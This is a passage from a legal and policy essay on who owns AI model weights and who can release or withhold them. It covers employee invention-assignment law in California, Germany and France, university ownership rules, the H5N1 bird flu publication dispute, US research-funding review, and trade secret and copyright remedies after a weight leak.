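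California law protects employees better after they leave a company. In *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020), a designer of surfing attractions had left his employer and then patented new designs. His old contract assigned the company later inventions that grew out of his work there, and a trial court awarded it the patents. The Federal Circuit reversed. Manatt's *California Law* explains that the assignment was invalid because California voids contracts that restrain people from a lawful trade.

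Some employers instead presume that they own any invention a former employee discloses or tries to patent soon after leaving. Nixon Peabody's *Invention assignment agreement nearly blocks path to major jury award* (2025) reproduces a clause that applies this presumption for a year, unless the former employee proves that he both conceived the invention and first put it into practice after he left. When a company called Headwater sued Samsung over patents, Samsung used the clause to argue that Headwater had no right to sue. A researcher who publishes a model four months after leaving a lab could face the same presumption, and she would need dated records to rebut it.

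### One researcher and her models

In this example, the researcher in the invented lab works in California. Under her contract, she "hereby assigns" to the lab all inventions, software, data and other work product, as far as section 2870 allows, and she needs an officer's approval to publish anything confidential. The lab sells language models. In the evenings she trains a small language model, and as a hobby she also trains a model that identifies birdsong.

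| What she trains, and how | Owner under her contract | Owner if she had no contract | May she publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, at home, with public methods | The lab | Probably the researcher | Only with approval |
| Birdsong model, at home, with public methods | The researcher | The researcher | Yes |
| Birdsong model, on the lab's computers | The lab | Probably the researcher | Only with approval |
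| Language model, on the lab's computers, as part of her job | The lab | The lab | Only with approval |
| Either model, at home, with the lab's secret methods | The lab | Open to dispute | Only with approval |

If an AI lab's employee trains a language model at home, the model belongs to the lab even if she paid for the electricity, because it relates to the lab's business. A birdsong model would be hers as long as the lab does nothing similar. A lab that describes its research as general-purpose AI could argue that every model relates to its business, and no court has yet decided how far that argument extends.

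If she moves the birdsong model to the lab's computers for a weekend, she loses the protection of section 2870. Ownership then depends on her contract, whose broad wording favours the lab. Without a contract she would probably still own the model, because the lab did not hire her to identify birds. The lab could discipline her for misusing its machines and might have a shop right in any invention.

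In the last row, the answer depends on what she learned at work. If she only became good at applying published techniques, that skill is hers and the first two rows apply. If she uses an unpublished method for filtering training data, she has used the lab's trade secrets and loses the statutory protection. Her duty of confidentiality would also apply even if a court decided that she owned the model, so she couldn't publish it in a way that revealed the method. Resigning first would probably free her later work from the assignment, as it did for the surfing designer, but she still couldn't use the secret.

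The law is less certain than the table makes it look. Section 2870 does not define "invention", so a court might treat weights differently from a machine or a chemical process. Contracts can be unclear too. In *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment* (2010), a dispute over who owned the idea for the Bratz dolls, a designer had assigned to Mattel what he created "at any time during my employment". Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, found that the phrase could mean the whole period he worked there, including nights and weekends, or only his working hours.

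### Germany and France

A German statute governs employees' inventions, and a contract can't worsen the employee's position in advance. A *service invention* is one that arises from the employee's duties or rests substantially on the company's experience or activities, so it can be something she made at home. She must report it to the employer and keep it secret until the employer releases it. If the employer doesn't release it within four months, the rights pass to the employer, which then owes her reasonable compensation.

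Any other invention is free. If it falls within the employer's field, the employee must offer the company at least a non-exclusive right to use it before exploiting it elsewhere. A German employer can therefore end up with something like a shop right in a home invention in the lab's own field, which a Californian employer could own outright. The German statute covers only inventions that could qualify for a patent or a German utility model, a simpler form of protection. German copyright law gives the employer all the economic rights in computer programs that staff write as part of their duties.

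French law normally leaves copyright with the person who created a work, even if she did it as an employee, and it voids contracts that transfer all of an author's future works at once. But the economic rights in software that employees write in the course of their duties, or on the employer's instructions, go directly to the employer. French authors can usually withdraw a work from publication if they compensate the publisher, but software authors lose that right unless their contract preserves it.

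These exceptions may not cover an AI model's weights, because it isn't obvious that a file of learned numbers is a program. If a French court decided that copyright protects weights but that they are not software, the ordinary rule would apply, and researchers might still hold the rights even though their lab had relied on the software exception. Both rulings are uncertain, and the researchers' duty of confidentiality would still restrict them, but a careful employer would get a specific written transfer of the rights.

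### Contracts that leave more with staff

Employers can claim less than the law allows. GitHub, the code-hosting company, published its own staff contract, the Balanced Employee Intellectual Property Agreement, for others to reuse. According to GitHub's *Work/life balance in employee intellectual property agreements*, the company claims only work that someone creates as its employee or contractor and that either relates to an existing or prospective product, is intended for the company's use, or relies on the company's intellectual property or endorsement. Using company equipment makes no difference, and the terms also apply outside California.

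Under such a contract, the researcher would keep her birdsong model even if she trained it on a work laptop. It is less clear who would own the language model she built in the evenings, because it relates to a product and ownership would depend on whether she made it "as an employee". But the contract wouldn't give her any right to release the models she builds for the lab, so adopting it would hardly affect the lab's ability to withhold them.

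Google reaches a similar result case by case. In its public guidance, it warns staff that it probably owns their personal projects because its business interests are so broad. An employee can submit a project to an internal Invention Assignment Review Committee, and if the committee sees no conflict, Google gives up its claim to the copyright. The people making the decision can therefore examine the project before she publishes it. A lab could use the same procedure to catch personal projects with dangerous abilities, but only if staff submit them.

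### A staff veto modelled on Twitter's patent agreement

According to IPWatchdog's *Beware Twitter's New Patent Agreement Scheme* (2012), engineers normally sign an agreement that irrevocably gives the company any patents related to their work. Twitter (2012) published a draft alternative, the Innovator's Patent Agreement, which would give employees some power over patents the company owned. Twitter promised to use the patents only defensively unless the inventor permitted offensive litigation.

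The promise was meant to outlast Twitter's ownership of the patents. A buyer would also need the inventor's consent for an offensive suit, according to *The Twitter “Patent Hack”* (2012), a post by the investment firm Union Square Ventures. Twitter also promised not to threaten inventors to get their consent, Tech Monitor reported. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the idea because engineers would no longer discover that someone had used their work to attack others.

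Twitter's Innovator's Patent Agreement defined "defensive" use broadly, however. Silicon UK reported that Twitter could use a patent against a company that sued or threatened it, or against an infringer that had been the aggressor in any patent suit in the previous ten years. Large technology companies sue each other often enough that this could include many of Twitter's likely opponents. *Twitter's "Innovator's Patent Agreement"* (2012), a post on the programmer Marco Arment's blog, answered the general praise with a call for perspective and directed readers to that definition.

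An AI lab could copy this structure. Its staff would assign the weights to the lab as usual, and the lab would promise not to publish them without written consent from certain contributors. The lab could still offer hosted access, much as Twitter could still use its patents in defence. If the lab prepared to publish without consent, a contributor could ask a court to stop it. Because these contributors could veto a release but could not release the model themselves, the arrangement would make the lab more likely to withhold a model, including one it ought to publish.

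A patent usually names a few inventors, but hundreds of people can contribute to a large model. If twenty of them held vetoes and each independently approved 80% of good releases, only about 1% of those releases would go ahead. The contract would have to name a small group of veto holders, and whoever chose them would have much of the power over releases.

The comparison with patents fails on enforcement. Twitter could win an offensive patent case only in court, where the company it had sued would have every reason to point out that the inventor had not agreed. A lab can upload a model without going to court, so the contributor would have to learn of the plan beforehand and get an order before the upload finished. Afterwards, she could at best claim damages. The lab could make the veto effective by also requiring her cryptographic key to unlock the weights for export, but most of the protection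 would then come from the key.

Another problem is that the weights may pass to someone else. A patent is listed in a public register, and nobody can exploit it without claiming to own or license it, whereas anyone who gets a copy of the weights can run them without showing any right to them. A company that bought the lab might accept the promise as part of the deal, but someone who stole the weights would ignore it.

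An inventor who refused to let Twitter sue left other companies free to use the technology, whereas a contributor who refuses to let a lab publish its weights keeps them from outsiders, including people who would have used the model to defend their networks. A lab might want an exception like Twitter's, for instance one that lets it publish once a rival has released a comparable model. But commercial pressure to publish would be strongest then, so the exception could remove the contributor's veto when it was most needed.

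A lab could instead use the clause to give each contributor a licence to publish the weights. Any contributor could then release the model alone, and the company would have no ground for asking a court to stop them. This would expose the lab to the unilateralist's curse, which is the increased chance, when many people can each act alone, that one of them misjudges the risks and goes ahead.

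## Where researchers keep rights in their own work

Universities have long let professors submit papers to journals without approval, which company researchers usually need. This freedom covers writing, but most universities act more like other employers when it comes to software, data and inventions, and a trained model has something in common with all three.

### The academic exception

By long custom, and usually by written policy, US professors own the copyright in their articles, even though writing them is part of the job and a literal reading of the work-made-for-hire rule would give the copyright to the university. This *academic exception* also covers books and lecture notes. In *Weinstein v. University of Illinois* (1987), a federal appeals court called the tradition as old as copyright law, and the university conceded that a mathematics professor who proves a theorem owns the copyright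 in the article.

*Scholarly Portability in the Age of AI* (Yockey, 2026) links the exception to academic freedom. The American Association of University Professors declared in 1940 that professors should be free to do research and publish what they find, as long as they perform their other duties. Many universities also refuse research contracts that would let a sponsor veto publication, and accept only short delays to file a patent or remove the sponsor's trade secrets. Universities have deliberately given up the power to veto papers, which a company would keep.

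Different rules apply to research data, inventions and software. Research data often come with promises to funders and research subjects, which the university must keep even after the researcher leaves. Columbia University therefore owns the data and treats the professor as their custodian. Inventions can earn royalties, so universities usually require staff to assign them to the university, which then shares the income with the inventors. Software is partly text and partly a working tool, and many universities decide who owns it based on whether the author made *significant use* of their resources. A large computing facility, paid assistants or special funding may count as significant use, but a salary, an office, a desktop computer and the library don't.

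### Where a trained model falls

Training a model, or even fine-tuning one, often takes a computing cluster, so the university tends to own the model under the significant-use test. Yockey thinks this penalises new methods. A historian who writes a book on a laptop owns the manuscript, while a colleague who fine-tunes a model to analyse the same texts may lose her main research tool because her method needs more computing. Weights also fit the older categories badly. They work like software, but an algorithm derives them from data rather than a person writing them. Copyright may not cover them, in which case control depends on university policies and contracts.

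Yockey would sort research materials by their function. Prompts, notes and chat histories would belong to the scholar, and so would a model she fine-tuned mainly with her own time and money. Regulated data, such as medical records, would stay at the university. A model she could not have built without the university's cluster, data or engineers is harder to assign. She could take a copy to her next job, subject to any licence on the underlying model, and the university would keep a permanent, royalty-free right to use and develop its own copy. This resembles the shop right in patent law. Before anyone commercialised the model, her old and new universities would have to agree on how to share the revenue, but the old one could not block her.

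This rule would make a dangerous model harder to withhold. Two institutions would hold the weights, each with its own list of people who can copy them. The scholar's right to a copy would depend on her contribution and the university's investment, not on what the model can do, and every colleague who played a substantial role in building it would have the same right. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that someone approves a moderately harmful release is 16% with one decider and 29% with two. If four contributors each left with a copy and the university kept its own, there would be five deciders and the chance would be 58%.

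Those figures apply only if each holder is allowed to publish the weights, which is uncertain under Yockey's plan. The agreement between universities covers commercial use, and a free open-weight release may not count as commercial. A university could add an exception for hazardous models, but it would then have to name someone to decide which models are hazardous.

### Universities that let inventors choose

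Some universities already leave researchers more rights in their work. The University of Waterloo in Canada lets staff own most of what they create in their research. Iowa State University's policy, which Yockey cites, gives authors ownership of any software that can't be patented, unless it counts as work for hire. Stanford takes title to most inventions, but its policy has long allowed inventors to put theirs in the public domain if they believe that will best spread the technology and no agreement covering the work forbids it.

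Inventors at these universities still need other people's consent. Stanford requires co-inventors to act together, so each of them has a veto. A company that paid for the research may own the results by contract. If a researcher fine-tuned someone else's model, its licence may forbid her to pass it on, and Yockey notes that the university must then enforce the licence even if she would rather publish. University researchers, including the Munich group behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, have helped to build widely used models, so these terms can affect many people outside the university. Co-inventors, sponsors and licensors mostly use their right to refuse consent to protect their own stake in the work, and none of them is responsible for checking whether a stranger could misuse it.

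### What happened when Norwegian professors lost their rights

Until 2003, Norwegian university researchers had full rights to their inventions, under a rule known as the *professor's privilege*. A reform then gave the universities the majority of those rights, as is typical in the United States. Hvide and Jones (2018), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, used records of Norwegian workers, firms and patents to see what changed. They compared university researchers with Norwegians whom the reform did not affect, including people with doctorates who worked elsewhere. The calculation has the form

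effect = (U₂ − U₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where U is the rate at which university researchers start companies or file patents, C is the rate in the comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for the years before and after the reform. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as a recession.

Start-up and patenting rates among university researchers both fell by about half. Measures of the quality of their start-ups and patents fell too, which suggests that the universities were not just rejecting weak ideas. The researchers themselves blamed the reform. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, most of those who answered a survey said they had lost most of their rights.

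Germany ended its own professor's privilege in 2002, with more mixed results. Economists led by Dirk Czarnitzki compared professors with researchers unaffected by the change. Patenting fell overall, mainly because professors with existing ties to industry patented less. Professors without such ties patented more, perhaps because universities now handled and paid for the filing. *Incentives to Invent at Universities*, a digest of several papers by New Things Under the Sun, concludes that the European reforms were a mistake if the aim was to get more professors to invent things they could sell.

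An AI lab that gave its researchers ownership of their models could therefore expect more output from them, but these studies don't show whether the extra output would be safe. A patent on a way to make a toxin would count the same as a patent on a better valve, and the quality measures don't record harm to outsiders. The Norwegian universities also wanted more inventions on the market. Output fell because researchers had less reason to invent, not because a committee was refusing dangerous proposals.

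Professors also lost both control of their inventions and most of the income from them in the same reform. A lab that let staff release models but kept the revenue would give them only control, and the Norwegian figures can't show how much of the effect that would produce. Jones doesn't conclude that professors should get their full rights back, because universities have goals besides marketable research.

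### Who could stop the bird flu papers

Biologists have had to face the question of harm more directly. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made a similar virus. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

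According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for its opinion. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. But Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over the papers. The two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on such experiments, which did not cover publication, and extended it to about a year.

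Both journals were willing to cut the details if scientists with a legitimate need could still get them, but nobody found a way to arrange that. Most participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 thought selective sharing was unworkable and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reversed itself and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Its members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. One of them, Ken Berns, writes in *One Study, Two Paths* that they also changed their minds because no agency was willing to take on the job of passing the details to the right people. An AI lab that plans to give a model first to selected defenders needs someone to do the same job.

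The Dutch government had a stronger power, export control. In March 2012, CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported a minister's statement that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit. Many Dutch officials had wanted to block the paper outright, but export control was their only legal tool, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier at first refused to apply for a permit. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he had published without one. He then applied, and the government granted the permit on April 27, as Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012) reported.

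| Party | Power over the papers | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Could withdraw the papers or post them online, though Fouchier needed a Dutch permit | Revised the papers and published them |
| *Science* and *Nature* | Could cut or refuse the papers, but not stop publication elsewhere | Agreed to cuts on a condition, then published in full |
| US advisory board | Could only make recommendations | Recommended cuts, then full publication |
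| Dutch government | Could refuse a permit for Fouchier's paper | Granted the permit |

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Only the Dutch government had a legal veto, under rules against the spread of weapons, and it covered only Fouchier's paper. If the government had used it, readers could still have learned how to make a similar virus from Kawaoka's paper. In the United States, no law at the time stopped a researcher from posting such results online.

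Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, did not try to stop him either. It sued the Dutch government to overturn the permit requirement for scientific research and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Fouchier already had his permit, which left nothing to decide. European export rules exempt fundamental research, but the courts never settled whether work like Fouchier's qualifies.

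### Review before the experiment

Since the dispute, the US government has made its main checks on research when deciding what to fund. Epstein describes a 2013 framework for experiments expected to make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. Officials above the funding agency had to confirm that a project met seven conditions, including that the researchers expected to share the results broadly. A project whose results would have to stay secret therefore did not qualify for funding. Later policies extended this kind of review to other pathogens, and a 2024 policy combined the separate policies.

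On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the 2024 rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously damage society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. Under the new policy, researchers judge the risk of each project, whereas earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens.

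Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must state in writing whether her project falls, or might fall, into the banned category. If it might, she and a committee at her institution analyse the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. An institutional official certifies the application, and a single federal review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, on whether the project is safe to fund. The project needs approval from more than one person, and several people can stop it.

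The chain depends heavily on its first step, the researcher's own statement about her work. If she wrongly states that it raises no concern, her institution and the funding agency are supposed to notice. If they miss the error, the federal body may catch it in a random audit, but audits can cover at most 25% of such statements each year. A researcher who finds that her project may have become dangerous must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours.

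Violators can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding, and the government may treat a researcher's violation as her institution's. A university therefore has a strong financial reason to restrain a professor, even though she owns her papers. An AI company can similarly restrain its staff because it pays their salaries, but an outside funder or regulator would have to put comparable financial pressure on the company itself.

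The policy is much less strict about publication. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks, and journals "could consider" a stricter review than usual. A project's plan for reducing risks may also require researchers to tell the publisher before they submit a paper. The health department office ASPR says in its summary of the policy (2026) that the government does not intend to impede researchers from publishing basic or applied research.

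It is too early to know how well the system works. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and an earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work stays in force until the new reviews are ready. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear. The US National Institutes of Health also wants to strengthen universities' biosafety committees, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on a draft policy until October 19.

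The funding ban doesn't cover privately funded experiments, and the government acknowledges that stopping those would take new legislation. A university that receives federal life sciences money must report such work each year, while an institution that receives none is only encouraged to review it. Purely computational research, including building a model that designs new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once a federally funded researcher proposes to make one of those designs in a laboratory. If she has already published the model's weights, someone with private money can make the design without going through the policy's review.

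## What trade secret law and copyright can and cannot prevent

A lab can sue an employee who publishes its weights for breach of contract, but it has no contract with the strangers who download them. US trade secret law lets it sue some of those strangers, as long as the weights are still secret. Copyright would let it act against all of them, even after publication, but whether copyright protects weights is unsettled.

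### What a developer has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies bring trade secret claims in federal court, and most states have similar laws. Under the definitions in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a developer must prove that its weights were secret, that they had value because they were secret, and that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. It must also prove that the defendant *misappropriated* them, meaning wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used them.

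The Act covers all types of technical information, however stored, so a file of model weights can qualify. The law blog post *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) says only that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets. Hosted access keeps the weights secret. If the developer publishes them itself, it gives up trade secret protection for them, though it can still protect unpublished training methods.

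A trade secret must have economic value, and that value must come from the fact that people who could profit from the information don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and that a rival could start using the day it obtained them, easily meet this test.

A model that a lab has shelved as dangerous is harder to protect, because the Act covers only secrets related to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. A company could probably overcome this limit by arguing that the shelved model shares methods with models it sells, and that the Act also counts potential value. A non-profit institute that sells nothing would have a weaker federal claim and might have to sue under state law.

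Courts decide case by case whether an owner's precautions were reasonable. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists the usual ones for AI: tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, restricted repositories, staff training, exit procedures and contracts. Written Description reports that courts defer greatly to such efforts. The measures need not be perfect, so a leak doesn't by itself prove they were inadequate.

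Misappropriation often involves improper means, such as theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful. A lab can therefore use trade secret law to protect its own model file, but not to stop a rival from independently training an equally dangerous model.

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses nearly the same test. If the secret gets out, a person under a court order protecting it can have the order lifted unless he is responsible for the disclosure, so a leaker can't escape an order by publishing the rest of the secret.

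### Following a leak from the upload to the stranger's copy

Suppose the researcher in the invented lab copies the weights to her own drive on Monday. On Tuesday she sends the file to a friend who runs a download site, and on Wednesday he posts it.

The lab's strongest claim is against the researcher. She received the weights under a duty to keep them secret and disclosed them without consent, which is both misappropriation and a breach of contract. The Act's whistleblower immunity covers only confidential reports and court filings under seal, not posting a file publicly. The lab has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the leak.

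A court can award the lab either its actual loss plus any profit the researcher made that isn't already counted in that loss, or a reasonable royalty. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount, so a loss of $200 million could lead to an award of $600 million. But she gave the model away, so she has no profit to hand over, and she may own only a house and some savings. She might also deny that she acted maliciously, since she thought she was helping the public.

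A court order would help the lab most on Monday, while the only outside copy is on her drive. The Act allows an injunction against threatened misappropriation. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also have federal officers seize the drive without warning her. The U.S. Code allows this only if the lab shows from specific facts that she would evade an ordinary order, that it faces immediate and irreparable injury, and that she has the secret and would hide or move it if she knew. The lab must describe what the officers should take, say where it is as far as it reasonably can, and not publicize its request. The judge must hold a hearing within seven days, and until then nobody may connect the drive to a network unless both sides agree.

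This procedure could prevent a release only if the lab notices the copying and identifies the researcher before she sends the file. xAI took 17 days to notice the copying it alleged against its former engineer in 2025.

The friend had no duty to the lab before Tuesday, but he is liable if he discloses the weights when he knows, or has reason to know, that they came from someone with a duty to keep them secret. Receiving an unreleased model from an employee's private account would give him good reason to suspect this. If he honestly thought the lab had approved the release, he could not use that as an excuse for anything he did after receiving a letter from its lawyers. On Tuesday, a court order against him can still keep the weights from spreading, because the lab knows of only two people outside its systems who have the file.

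In *Saving Trade Secrets on the Internet*, Rowe (2007) describes a hypothetical software company that finds its source code on a website within six hours and has it removed at once. A man who has already downloaded a copy then offers it for $50, advertising it as "jacked from inside". He knows that someone stole the code, and few others may have it.

The company might still stop him. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) accepts that information can remain secret after someone posts it online, if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors don't generally learn of it. Someone who only downloads the file may be safer. EFF's *Misappropriation Of Trade Secrets* summarises a 1990s ruling, in litigation over Church of Scientology documents, that merely downloading information from the internet is not misappropriation because it involves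 no misconduct. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the later federal Act, which covers anyone who acquires a secret knowing that someone obtained it improperly, though the Act applies only if the information is still secret when they acquire it.

### Why a court can't make the weights secret again

The *Bunner* case concerned DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the copy protection on DVDs. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the protection system, believed that a Norwegian programmer had written DeCSS by reverse engineering a product whose license prohibited this. The program spread much as leaked weights might.

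| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6, 1999 | DeCSS first appears online |
| October 25 | The source code follows, and film industry lawyers learn of it |
| November 4 to 23 | The lawyers send 66 removal demands, and about 25 sites comply |
| December 27 | The association sues; at least 118 web pages have shown or linked to the program, and about 93 still do |
| January 21, 2000 | A trial court orders the defendants to stop posting it |
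| February 27, 2004 | The Court of Appeal reverses the order |

The lawsuit made DeCSS spread further. Programmers handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for the best way to distribute it. The trial judge had granted the order partly because he thought refusing it would encourage people who stole secrets to publish them as fast and as widely as possible.

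One of the defendants, Andrew Bunner, had reposted the program because he wanted Linux users to be able to play DVDs. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that the order did not violate his right to free speech if trade secret law justified it. The court left the Court of Appeal to decide whether trade secret law did justify the order, and the Court of Appeal found that the evidence was insufficient.

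The California Court of Appeal gave two main reasons. First, Bunner could be liable only if the information was still secret when he posted it, and the association had not shown when he posted it. Second, even if he was liable, an order against disclosing something anyone could already download would prevent no further harm. The association argued that Bunner was liable if he knew where the program came from. The judges answered that nearly everyone knows this in a well-publicised case, so any member of the public who passed the information on could be liable.

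The person who first took a secret can still owe damages after it becomes public. But the judges were troubled that an anonymous or penniless person could permanently destroy a valuable secret, "leaving no one to hold liable".

The ruling has limits as a guide to leaked weights. It applied state law to a preliminary order, on a thin record, and the judges stressed that they were not finally deciding the case. Weights are also much larger files than DeCSS, and most people can't run the biggest models at home, so a lab could argue that only a few people have really obtained them. That argument would be much weaker once the lab's competitors could download the file, because they are the people a trade secret must be kept from.

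Courts also measure secrecy by its commercial value, which is a poor guide to danger. Suppose the friend's site hosts the weights for three hours and one criminal group downloads them. The lab may still own a valid trade secret and win an order against every rival that tries to use the weights, but it has failed to keep the model from the people it feared most.

### Whether weights carry copyright

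Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that, under US law, copyright probably doesn't protect most model weights. If it did, a lab could demand the removal of copies years after a leak, because a copyright owner doesn't have to keep the work secret or prove that the person copying it knew it was stolen.

Henderson and Lemley's first reason for doubting that copyright protects model weights is that copyright requires a human author. People choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompts typed into an image generator to instructions for a commissioned artist, and does not treat the prompts as authorship of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's influence over its weights is at least as indirect. Their second reason is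 that copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer could reply that copying a program's *object code*, the ones and zeros a computer executes, infringes copyright even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from what a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

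They also consider some ways around the problem. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but anyone with the weights can run them with other software. A developer could also write some text, train the model to memorise it, and claim that every copy of the weights contains a copy of the text. But a developer would have good reason to avoid this argument, because it would support authors and publishers who sue AI developers on the grounds that models contain copies of their work.

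Chambers also considers copyright in weights unlikely, and reports that as of mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established it. Patents are no substitute, because bare numerical values don't fit any category of invention that US patent law recognises. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators prohibit harmful uses of AI than let companies control models through private rights, which can also obstruct competitors and safety researchers. They concede that without such rights developers will have fewer tools against misuse.

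Meta tried to use copyright anyway after someone leaked its LLaMA language model. In March 2023, it began sending takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted copies. The notices relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects a website from liability for what its users upload if the site promptly removes material that a copyright owner reports. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the material infringes copyright but doesn't have to prove infringement in court first.

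The person who uploaded the material can send a counter-notice. The site may then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The developer must therefore either let the copy return or ask a judge to rule on whether copyright protects weights at all. If the developer loses, every other developer will find such notices harder to use. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest its requests.

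Notices like these can still deter casual users, but a site that doubts the copyright claim may decide to ignore them.

European developers may also be able to rely on the EU's database right, which protects anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of those contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on a legal blog, argues that weights could qualify because they are separate numbers in a searchable file. The EU's top court has accepted that even a topographical map can be a database. Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment, such as retraining the model, can start a new term.

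The post acknowledges a weak point in the argument. The same court has ruled that only money spent on finding and organising existing contents counts, not money spent on creating them, and training seems to create the weights. The post suggests that the numbers already exist in some form in the training data and that training merely structures them. A judge could easily reject that, since no one could have looked up the weights before the training run. The right also belongs only to companies and individuals based in the EU, so a French developer might be able to use it while a Californian one probably could not.

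### Two engineers accused of taking secrets for gain

In 2025, xAI won an order barring its former engineer Xuechen Li from generative AI work at competitors until the company confirmed that its files had been deleted. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can restrict a former employee's new job only on evidence of a threat to misuse trade secrets, not merely because of what the employee knows. The judge can't bar the employee from taking the job altogether.

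Trade secret theft can also be a crime. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, software engineer Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking its secrets three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) adds that in 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train such models.

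Prosecutors first charged the former Google engineer in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, but upheld the trade secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

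Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. The judge also fined him. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today reports it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

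Both cases concern secrets that someone allegedly took for his own benefit or a rival's. The *Bunner* judges pointed out that such a defendant has as much interest as the owner in keeping the secret from everyone else, because it loses its value to him once it is public. Someone who wants everyone to have the weights has no reason to keep them secret, so a court has much less time to act.

Criminal law also applies less clearly to a public leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the ordinary theft offence requires the thief to know that the theft will hurt the owner and benefit someone else. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who publishes valuable weights knows that other companies will profit from them. The researcher would say that she wanted to protect the public and had no company in mind.

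An espionage charge would probably be harder to prove, although she might well foresee that foreign governments would download the file along with everyone else. In Ding's case, the judge found the evidence insufficient even though, according to Business Today, Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

### How a staff right to release would affect these claims

Suppose the lab now gives each of the fourteen employees who can read the weights file a contractual right to publish it. If one of them does, the lab has no trade secret claim against her, because disclosure is misappropriation only if the owner did not consent. The lab also has no such claim against the people who download the file, because they are liable only if someone broke a duty or used improper means.

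A right to release could weaken the lab's trade secret claims even if nobody uses it. If an outsider stole the weights and the lab sued him, he could argue that the lab had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, because it let fourteen people publish them whenever they liked. The lab would answer that every company has someone with the authority to publish its secrets, and that it used encryption and access controls to keep everyone else away from the weights. That answer would be convincing if two or three senior people held the right, but much less so if all 200 employees held it and none of them had to give a reason.

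Consent can also be implied. If managers have repeatedly let researchers publish weights without approval, an employee who does the same could argue that she reasonably believed the company consented, even if her contract required approval. To preserve its claims, a lab therefore has to apply its approval rules to harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

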